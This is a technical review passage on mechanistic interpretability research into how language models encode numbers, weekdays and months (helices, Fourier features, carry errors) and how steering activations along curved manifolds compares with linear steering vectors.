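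Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the line and the waves in one formula. They model the activation for the number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, fitted by regression, has nine columns, one for each function in the brackets. With a single period, the points wind around a line like a spring, and with four periods they form a generalised helix. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the activations of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

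To add two numbers with this code, a model can add their phases. For 37 + 48 and period 10, each unit is worth 36 degrees. The phase of 37 is 252 degrees and the phase of 48 is 288 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180 degrees, the phase of 5. The answer therefore ends in 5. The other terms work in the same way:

| Term | 37 | 48 | Sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
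| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd numbers |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| Period 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° | 85, 185, … |
| Linear | 37 | 48 | 85 | numbers near 85 |

In principle, the period of 100 gives the last two digits, but each unit is worth only 3.6 degrees. For the number 85, an error of 10 degrees leaves every number from 83 to 87 possible, and the shorter periods then identify 85. All four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100) divide 100, so none of them can distinguish 85 from 185. The linear term can distinguish them even if it is off by 40. Periods 2 and 5 repeat information from period 10, but they space the alternatives further apart, which makes them harder to confuse.

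Adding phases takes more than adding vectors. On the circle for period 10, 37 lies at (−0.31, −0.95) and 48 at (0.31, −0.95). The sum of these vectors is (0, −1.90), which points at 270 degrees, half of the required 540. The correct point follows from the product formula that small networks use for modular addition:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = −0.10 − 0.90 = −1

The matching formula for the sine gives 0, so the result is (−1, 0), at 180 degrees. Researchers call this method the Clock algorithm.

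### How well the helix holds up

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of them correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They ran each model on a sum a′ + b and replaced the activation at a′ with the helix's value for a different number a. They then measured how much the score of a + b rose. For comparison, they also patched in the real activation for a, its first nine principal components, the circles without the linear term, and a polynomial in a with nine terms. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J:

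| Task | Real activation | Helix | PCA | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real activation, compared with 73% for PCA. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, the helix had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Removing the helix from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

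The evidence for the linear term is much weaker, because the circles alone reach 82%. This is partly because a never exceeds 99 in the test, so the circle with period 100 is enough to identify it. PCA does better than the helix in the last three tasks, so the activations must contain useful information that the formula omits. The polynomial does as well as the helix on division by 5, which suggests that the model relies more on the number's size in that task.

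All three models also form a helix for the answer at the last token, although this helix has less effect in Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. The inputs to the most important neurons in these MLPs vary periodically with a, b and a + b. The model kept roughly three quarters of its performance when these inputs were replaced with waves fitted to them.

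Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the MLPs use the product formula, but other methods could produce the same helix. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models add using a collection of heuristics, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than a single algorithm.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers in the MLP at layer 18. Before this MLP, they could change one of the two numbers by replacing a small subspace of the activation. After it, they could no longer do this cleanly, but they could change the sum. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, perform most of the addition, and the model reuses them for questions about months and weekdays. The neurons fall into separate groups, each of which computes the sum for one period. Probes could reliably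 recover periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

Either an algorithm or a set of heuristics could involve groups of specialised neurons. Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of weighted sums, the kind of operation the product formula needs, but this does not prove that they use the formula. When Feucht and colleagues set the phases to those of another number, the model's answers moved towards that number, but only when the researchers also made the circles ten times larger. The model probably has other information about the sum that a change of normal size does not override.

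### Where the waves come from

The waves look very similar in different models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared the input vectors of number tokens in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families (*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, 2025). The similarities between numbers matched across models more closely than the similarities between random word pieces did, though the match was weaker for some Phi models. All eight models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies, but the researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number for which the agreement was perfect.

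Shared frequencies do not show that the models have learned anything about arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, other kinds of language models and older word vectors. The same peaks appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

Fu and colleagues prove that a peak can be arbitrarily high while a linear probe stays near chance. For example, suppose a model represents the numbers 0 to 999 by a single coordinate, with each odd number 1 above the even number before it. If each even-odd pair starts 0.001 above the previous pair, all the even numbers lie below 0.5 and all the odd ones at 1 or above, so a threshold separates them. If each pair starts 10 above the previous one, the coordinates run 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 and so on, and no threshold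 separates odd from even. The peak at period 2 is equally high in both cases, because it depends only on the average difference between odd and even numbers.

Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text, then used a probe to predict each number's last digit from its vector. The probe was right about 87% of the time for a transformer. For an LSTM, an older recurrent design, its accuracy was near the 10% expected by chance, even though the LSTM had a higher peak at period 10. Adding residual connections to the LSTM largely solved the problem.

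The training text also affects how a model encodes numbers. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random in proportion to how often it appears overall, the transformer kept its peaks but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. When they moved whole sequences of numbers into unrelated texts, accuracy was about 36%. With at most one number in each training sequence, it was about 50%. A model therefore learns the last digit partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, had a smaller effect. Switching the transformer from Muon to the more common AdamW lowered the probe's accuracy from 87% to 75%, while for Mamba-2, another design, AdamW was slightly better.

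Tokenisation has a larger effect when a model learns addition from scratch. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, transformers developed waves with the expected periods under both optimisers, and probes for the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. Each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so the model has to learn sums that wrap around. With numbers below 1,000 and no sum above 999, every number is a single token and nothing wraps around. The waves then varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance. Fu and colleagues used only two random starts per optimiser, but Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on single-token sums. The model learned no Fourier features and reached 94.4% accuracy instead of 99.7%.

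Zhou and colleagues showed that a smaller GPT-2 learns addition better with pretrained input vectors for numbers. Trained entirely from scratch, the model answered 54% of sums correctly. When they kept the number vectors from ordinary pretraining and trained only the other weights from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. The periods also depend on the base in which numbers are written. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, training on sums in base 15 gave accurate probes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, while training in base 16 gave none.

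### One code or several

The digit circles and the waves are nearly the same code. The circle for the units digit is the wave with period 10. The circle for the tens digit places 30 to 39 all at 108 degrees, while the wave with period 100 spreads them from 108 to 140.4 degrees. If a probe rotates this wave back by 16.2 degrees, every number is closest to the point for its own tens digit, so Levy and Geva's probes could have succeeded on either code. The distance between 39 and 40 is a better test, because they lie 36 degrees apart on the circle for tens digits but only 3.6 degrees apart on the wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers left out of the fit lay between their neighbours on the helix, which is slight evidence for the wave.

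The codes for a number's size and for its remainders coexist in the same activation, and neither replaces the other from layer to layer. Štefánik and colleagues trained sine-wave probes on numbers in natural sentences. A probe trained on one middle layer also worked on the other middle layers, but usually not on the first or last layer, where the information is spread over many more features. The main change between layers is which number the waves represent. When GPT-J adds two numbers, the last token first receives their helices and later contains the helix of their sum.

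Researchers disagree about how gradually the sum appears across a model's layers. When Zhou and colleagues converted GPT-2-XL's intermediate activations directly into predictions, the predictions from layers 20 to 30 were often within 10 of the answer but rarely exact. Štefánik and colleagues' probes recovered exact sums early in other models, which suggests that some of the apparent refinement comes from how the activations are read.

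### Tracing mistakes to the code

If a model stores numbers in noisy codes, its mistakes should show which part of the code failed. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of the GPT-J errors they counted were multiples of 10, as expected if the short periods were right and the size was wrong. But a misplaced carry can produce the same errors, since it changes one digit of the answer by 1.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carries in Qwen3-4B using sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit per token. For each digit position, they define a carry potential Φ by adding up the column totals to its right, after dividing the nearest total by 10, the next by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part of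 Φ, in this case 1.

Their error model adds random noise to Φ before rounding down, so mistakes should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two whole numbers. The errors followed this pattern with an R² of 0.80 and a noise level of about 0.05. At that level, a potential of 0.95 leads to a wrong carry 16% of the time, and a potential of 0.85 only about 0.1% of the time.

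Probes on the last layer also showed that the carry was the weak point. Wen and colleagues rebuilt each digit from two probes, one for the column's own sum and one for the carry, and got 86.7% of the digits right. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

The noise may not be random. Baeumel and colleagues argued in 2025 that models look only a short way ahead when they compute a carry. A model that ignored everything beyond the next two columns would underestimate Φ by up to 0.03, so its errors would also cluster near whole numbers. Comparing sums with the same Φ but different digits in the distant columns would help distinguish the two explanations. Neither explanation attributes the errors to the Fourier features, because Wen and colleagues measured the carry, not the phases.

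Štefánik and colleagues tested the waves more directly. When a model gave a wrong product or quotient, they moved its activation towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. Because they used the correct answer and chose the best strength of the shift for each layer, the result shows that later layers respond to the waves, but not that noise in the waves caused the errors. In another test, a probe on at least one layer recovered the correct answer for 94% of wrong divisions but only 26% of wrong multiplications. Many of the division errors therefore seem to arise after the model has computed the answer.

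*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) tested whether the noisy carry also explains errors in multiplication. The noisy carry predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on products of two-digit numbers worse than a constant would. Across all the problems, the model's wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random wrong digits. This effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, both of which were much less accurate overall.

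Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. This would fit a code in which the period-2 wave is intact and the period-5 wave is wrong, since the digit would then be off by 2, 4, 6 or 8. They did not look at the model's activations. Measuring the phases of both waves when the model gives a wrong answer would test the idea directly.

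## Whether models compute with the weekday and month circles

A model that places the weekdays on a circle could work out "two days from Monday" by rotating Monday's point by two sevenths of a turn. Small networks trained on modular addition do something similar. But the model could also look up the answer in a table of the 49 combinations of weekday and number of days, or count Monday as 1, add 2 and convert 3 back into Wednesday. All three methods give the same answer and are compatible with a circle at the word "Monday", so finding the circle does not show which method the model uses.

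### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues gave models weekday prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and month prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They used every starting day with steps of one to seven days and every starting month with steps of one to twelve months. They took the highest-scoring day or month as the model's answer.

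| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected by chance | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than chance on weekday and month arithmetic, so a model can have a circle without being able to compute with it. Mistral and Llama fail when the same kind of problem is written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

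The models' mistakes do not show which method they use. Of Mistral's 19 wrong month answers, 17 were one month too early. Rotating slightly too little around the circle would explain this, but so would counting the starting month as the first step. All 20 of Llama's wrong weekday answers were Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, which looks more like a bias toward certain days than an imprecise rotation.

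To intervene on the circle, Engels and colleagues first trained what they call a circular probe. They reduced the activation x at the starting day's token to its five leading principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a unit circle. Together, the two steps form a single map Q:

Qx ≈ c(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Here α is the number of the day, from 0 to 6. To change the day to α′, they replaced x with

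x_new = x̄ + Q⁺(c(α′) − Qx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all prompts, and the pseudoinverse Q⁺ converts a change in the two circle coordinates into a change in the activation. Outside the plane of the circle, every prompt now has the same average values. This removes any other copy of the day at that token, which later layers might otherwise use. The new point on the circle comes from the day's number alone, not from another run of the model.

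In early layers, this replacement moved the scores towards the new answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a run with the new day, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than copying only the five principal components. But that comparison is uneven, because copying only the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and it may still have contained the old day. The effect dropped at layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the final token.

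Intervening on the weekday plane also worked when the plane came from clustering SAE latents instead of from a probe trained on these prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE plane moved the difference between the two answers' scores to 2.01 in favour of the new answer, compared with 2.58 for the probe's plane. When the researchers applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave 2.32, while the probe's plane had almost no effect.

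Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, using 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2. They concluded from Mistral's answers that the angle encodes the day. But this pattern does not require rotation. Suppose later layers have a separate detector for each day, which measures the dot product with that day's point. At radius r and angle θ, the detector for the day at angle θᵢ gives

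r cos(θ − θᵢ)

The nearest day's detector is therefore the strongest at every radius above zero, and the model could look up the answer from there. A lookup also needs only seven distinct points, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that the days behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

The circular replacement has the same limitation, because changing Monday to Tuesday should move the answer by one day whether the model rotates around the circle, looks up the answer or counts.

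Engels and colleagues also looked for a circle in the answer. The leading principal components at Mistral's final token showed no obvious circle. They then subtracted what a regression could predict from the starting day alone or the step alone, and the remainder at layer 25 formed a clear circle of answers. They suggest that late MLPs may use a trigonometric algorithm. The circle could equally represent an answer the model had already computed another way.

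### Sums that go past twelve

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues studied the final token, where Llama 3.1 8B forms its answer. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and ordinary sums such as 6 + 8. For each task, they trained subspaces of up to 8 or 16 dimensions so that patching one subspace alone would change the answer in a predicted way. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

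Just before the MLP at layer 18, copying the starting point worked in 93–99% of tests on the three calendar tasks, and copying the step worked in 96–99%. Just after this MLP, the success rate for copying the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while copying the answer worked in 85–98% of tests. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs. These percentages may be somewhat too high because the training and test pairs came from the same small set of prompts. All 4,096 weekday pairs used the roughly 70 weekday prompts that the model answered correctly.

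Llama adds ordinary numbers in the same MLP, so the researchers tested whether the two tasks use the same representation. They copied the activations in the learned subspaces from a calendar question into an unrelated addition prompt. Copying from "six months after August" made the model answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month. Across the month questions, the model gave either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The extra 100 may appear because calendar sums are small, so the copied activation need not specify the hundreds digit.

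A pure rotation would not produce these answers, because 9 and 21 are the same point on a circle of twelve months, September. Questions with these two sums gave different numbers when copied into an addition prompt, so Llama still had the full sum at layer 18, before reducing it to a month. The intervention also gave the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that the model had originally answered wrong, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". Many errors therefore seem to arise when the model converts the sum back into a month.

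Copying also worked in the other direction. When the source was 6 + 8, the model's output for a month question was February. At the best layers, this method gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, it was about as accurate as the model without intervention.

Feucht and colleagues also looked for a circle of answers at the final token, but could not reliably find one before layers 22 to 25, well after the sum had appeared. This is weaker evidence against rotation, because they searched only the five leading principal components. In Mistral, the answer circle became visible only after Engels and colleagues removed the contributions of the two inputs, and a circle at layer 18 of Llama could have been missed for the same reason. The evidence from sums above twelve does not depend on this search.

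The model's accuracy also seems to be evidence against rotation. With steps of up to twelve months, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered every question whose answer fell in the same calendar year, but only about two thirds of those that went past December. On a circle, going past December should be no harder than going past June. But this difficulty also depends on the wording of the prompt. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, used the "calendar math" prompt and found that the same model answered 95% of 144 questions correctly, making only seven errors although 78 of the questions go past December. They compared only the scores of the twelve months, which may have raised the result.

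### How the shared neurons add

The 28 neurons that perform most of this addition are those whose output vectors lie largely in the learned subspace for the answers to ordinary sums. Feucht and colleagues tested them by setting either these neurons or all the others in the layer-18 MLP to zero. For the calendar tasks, the table gives accuracy for steps within one cycle:

| Task | Normal model | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
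|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The neurons matter for every task and for questions with different wording. But accuracy on the calendar tasks stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the answer.

For the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a weighted sum that depends mainly on the starting time by one that depends mainly on the step. In one neuron, for instance, the first factor is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is large when the step leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. A large product therefore indicates that the starting hour plus the step also leaves a remainder of 1. In the months task, disabling only the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even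 moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

Feucht and colleagues also trained probes for the phases of sums, using only ordinary addition, and then used the probes to steer answers to calendar questions. In "four months after March", for example, the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, so setting the phases to those of 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the answers moved to the intended targets in all three calendar tasks, which supports the idea that ordinary addition and calendar questions share a code.

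As with ordinary sums, the steering needed circles ten times their normal size, and its success varied by question. The model's answers to "seven months after January" followed most of the targets, but its answers to "three months after January" mostly did not.

The weekday results are harder to interpret. Copying between weekday questions and ordinary sums gave consistent results only if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays, though disabling the 28 neurons clearly damages its answers. Months are the clearest case because they have a standard numbering and, unlike hours, do not appear as numbers in the question.

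### Different steps of the same computation

The two sets of results are compatible because Engels and colleagues intervened on the starting day's token, while Feucht and colleagues intervened where the model forms the answer. To find the month six months after August, Llama could represent August on a circle at the August token, convert it to 8, add 6 at the final token and convert 14 to February. If researchers moved August to September on the circle, the sum would become 15 and the answer would become March, even though the addition step involves no rotation.

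Converting a point on the circle to a number would require a non-linear step. After the circular replacement, only two coordinates at the starting month's token distinguish one month from another. A weighted sum of these coordinates gives a wave that repeats every twelve months, while the number code uses periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The MLPs could perform the conversion. Patching experiments by Engels and colleagues show that MLPs at the input tokens contribute to the answer, but these experiments used Llama 3 8B rather than Llama 3.1 8B, and neither group traced the conversion.

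Haim and McNamee found the same division between early and late layers in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Interventions on the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while interventions on the final token worked mainly in the last third. The pattern was the same for weekday and clock questions. The interventions added differences between average activations and did not isolate a circle or a sum. They therefore show where each kind of information affects the answer, but not how the model adds.

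The circular interventions show that two coordinates are enough to convey a question's starting day to later layers. Engels and colleagues did not remove the circle while leaving the rest of the activation intact, so their results do not show that it is necessary. The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B show that the model computes an ordinary sum as an intermediate step, though another method could also make a smaller contribution. These experiments do not explain how the model converts the sum back into a month.

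Feucht and colleagues studied only one model in depth and warn against assuming that others use the same mechanism. They also tested only steps forward in time, not questions such as "what month is four months before July?" It seems plausible that a language model would reuse ordinary addition, which it probably needs more often than calendar arithmetic. A small network trained only on modular addition has no ordinary addition to reuse.

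Copying activations from month questions into addition prompts would test how Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B compute months. They answered 85% and 70% of Haim and McNamee's month questions correctly. "Two months after January" and "three months after December" both lead to March, but their sums are 3 and 15. If the copied activations made a model answer 3 and 15, it would be adding as Llama does. If the model answered 3 both times, it would already have wrapped the sum around the year, as a rotation would.

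## Steering along a curve instead of a straight line

The interventions on weekdays and months replaced one value with another. Moving an activation gradually also requires choosing a path. Ordinary steering follows the straight line between two values, which on a ring passes through the interior. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. Ordinary text rarely produces weekday activations there, so training has done little to shape how later layers respond to them.

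The effect of this path depends on how many dimensions the days occupy. Suppose a later layer scores each day by the dot product with that day's point. On a flat circle, the halfway point gives 0.20 for Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.05 for Monday and Thursday, so the days in between still score highest, but by a very small margin. If each day instead has its own direction at right angles to the others, the halfway point gives 0.5 for Monday and Thursday and 0 for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the answer jumps from Monday to Thursday. Real activations probably lie between these extremes.

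### Following the averages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations along a fitted curve instead. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged the reduced activations for each answer, and fitted a spline (a smooth curve made of cubic pieces) through the averages. To steer, they moved along this curve in 50 steps and recorded the model's probability for each day at every step.

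They compared two probability distributions p and q using the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = |√p − √q| / √2

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. If one run gives Monday 90% and Tuesday 10%, and another gives the reverse, the distance is 0.63. The distance cannot exceed 1, so a confident "Wednesday" and a confident "Thursday" are both almost 1 away from a confident "Monday". Wurgaft and colleagues therefore fitted a second curve through the model's average output distributions and measured distances along it.

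The table compares both routes on four tasks. The correlations measure how closely distances between activations match distances along the output curve. The departures measure how far the steered outputs strayed from that curve, summed over the whole path, so lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight lines | Departure, curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
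| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve shifted probability from each value to its neighbour. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between distant values, and near the middle of the line the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any single value.

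The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. If one joined 24 random points in alphabetical order, the distance between two points along the path would be almost proportional to the number of letters between them. Distances along two unrelated paths of this kind would therefore have a correlation close to 1.

The steering results are better evidence, but part of them follows from the method. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it is unsurprising that the model answers Tuesday and then Wednesday. Straight segments from each average to the next would be a more demanding baseline, because they pass through the same points without assuming a smooth curve.

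Another difference is that linear steering overwrote the whole activation, while manifold steering changed only the 64 components. This cannot explain the gap for weekdays or letters, because 64 components can hold all the variation among the activations from their 49 and 48 prompts. It may contribute to the gap for months and ages.

### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs, starting from the straight line. The search moved towards the activation curve, though it could have stayed close to the line if many different activations gave the same probabilities. For weekdays, the match with the curve had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24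 for ages. This result does not depend on forcing activations through the averages, but it does depend on the layer, since only a few layers separate layer 28 from the output.

The model could have learned the order of weekdays and months from text, so Wurgaft and colleagues tested a structure it could not have seen in training. They assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5 × 5 grid. Each prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words, with each word next to the previous one on the grid. The model learned from the prompt which words could follow which, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Distances along the sheet had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the corresponding sheet of outputs, compared with 0.90 for distances along straight lines. For a 9 × 9 cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

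Changing one coordinate of the sheet moved the predicted position along one direction of the grid and barely moved it along the other. Linear steering again jumped between the endpoints. The researchers supplied the grid coordinates when they fitted the sheet, so the experiment shows that the coordinates can control the output, but not that someone could discover them without knowing the grid.

Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. The activations for different car positions followed a curve that almost closed on itself, because the network gave similar activations to the two ends of the track. Distances along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances in "behaviour", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But here they calculated behaviour from how close an activation was to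 the average activation for each position, so a close match was almost guaranteed. The decoded frames are stronger evidence, because moving along the curve made the car climb smoothly, while the straight path produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car before it jumped to the end.

### Llama's estimate of a mean

A model's uncertainty can also have a curved representation. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers call this the model's belief about the mean and standard deviation. Unlike the beliefs in the hidden Markov experiments, it comes from a model trained on ordinary text.

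As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations formed a smooth, strongly curved line. Varying the standard deviation gave another curve. Adding displacements along the two curves did not reproduce the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation, which is evidence against treating the curves as independent terms in a sum of manifolds.

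Sarfati and colleagues then tried to raise the predicted mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700 moved the mean but made the distribution much wider. Following a spline through the averages largely preserved the distribution's width.

A straight path need not have this effect. In an exact normal distribution with standard deviation 100, the score of a number x (the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant) is −(x − mean)²/20,000. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives

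−(x − 500)²/20,000 − 2

This is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation, since normalisation cancels the constant −2. Sarfati and colleagues steered last-layer activations, which the model converts into scores by rescaling them and taking weighted sums. The widening therefore probably occurs because the model's scores differ from this ideal, perhaps for numbers far from the mean.

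Wide distributions can also arise naturally. In another experiment, the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after the first thousand. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. An observer who gave the two distributions equal probability would also make a wide prediction, with a standard deviation of 224. The model therefore leaves the curve of constant spread as it updates from one distribution to the other. Steering along that curve is the right way to change only the mean, but it doesn't reproduce how the model updates on its own.

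### When ordinary steering vectors fail

Most behaviours that researchers want to control, such as refusal or sycophancy, have no known order like that of the weekdays. Researchers usually compute a steering vector for such a behaviour by averaging the differences in activations between pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), cites earlier findings that these vectors can work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual inputs.

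Braun studied steering in Llama 2 7B Chat using 36 sets of two-option questions about the model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Vectors trained with different prompt styles pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well.

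The differences between examples can disagree even when a concept is perfectly regular. If the weekdays lie on a circle, the seven arrows from each day to the next add up to zero, so the average difference for "one day later" gives no direction to steer in. Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. However, low agreement does not establish a curve, because noisy examples or a label that covers several unrelated behaviours would also make the differences disagree.

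Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, replaced the single direction with a curved path that requires no known ordering. Their method uses kernel PCA, which applies PCA to products of the activation's coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. It never has to list these products, because a simple function gives their dot products directly:

k(x, y) = (x · y + γ)ᵖ, with p = 2 or 3

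In the new space, the method adds a fixed vector that points from the average of examples without the behaviour to the average of examples with it. It then converts the result back into an activation, which can only be done approximately, and restores the part of the original activation that kernel PCA did not capture. A straight step in the new space becomes a step in the original space whose direction and size depend on the starting point. With p = 1, the method reduces to linear steering in a PCA subspace.

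On artificial data spread over patches of a sphere, linear steering and Curveball performed about equally when the curvature was low. When it was high, Curveball's points strayed about a third as far from the surface. Raval and colleagues then tested two small language models on multiple-choice questions, measuring the increase in the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour:

| Model and method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Self-awareness | Corrigibility (accepting correction) |
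|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, linear | 16% | 15% | 14% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | 47% | 28% | 24% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, linear | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | 14.9% | 6.7% | 25.4% | 93.4% |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons. In open-ended writing, where another language model rated humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness from 0 to 100, it did better in three comparisons, worse in four and the same in one. It raised the rudeness score by 100 points in Phi, compared with 61 for linear steering, but by only 26 in Llama, compared with 86.

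Linear steering hardly affected Phi's multiple-choice answers, though it changed the tone of Phi's writing by 61 to 90 points. The large gaps for Phi in the table may therefore partly reflect a weak baseline. The results support trying non-linear steering, but they are poor evidence that these behaviours lie on curves, since a more flexible method can perform better for other reasons.

### Seven steps around the ring

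The spline fitted to weekdays passes through seven averages, and every point between them is interpolated. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested whether these interpolated points have a meaningful effect on the model. They fitted the same kind of ring in Llama 3.1 8B, but at the weekday's own token in layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They then moved the activation around the ring at constant speed and measured the effect at the end of the sentence.

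The model's output changed in seven steps, staying nearly constant while the activation was near one day of the week and changing rapidly on the way to the next. A small movement along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect on layer 28 when the activation was between days as when it was at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL.

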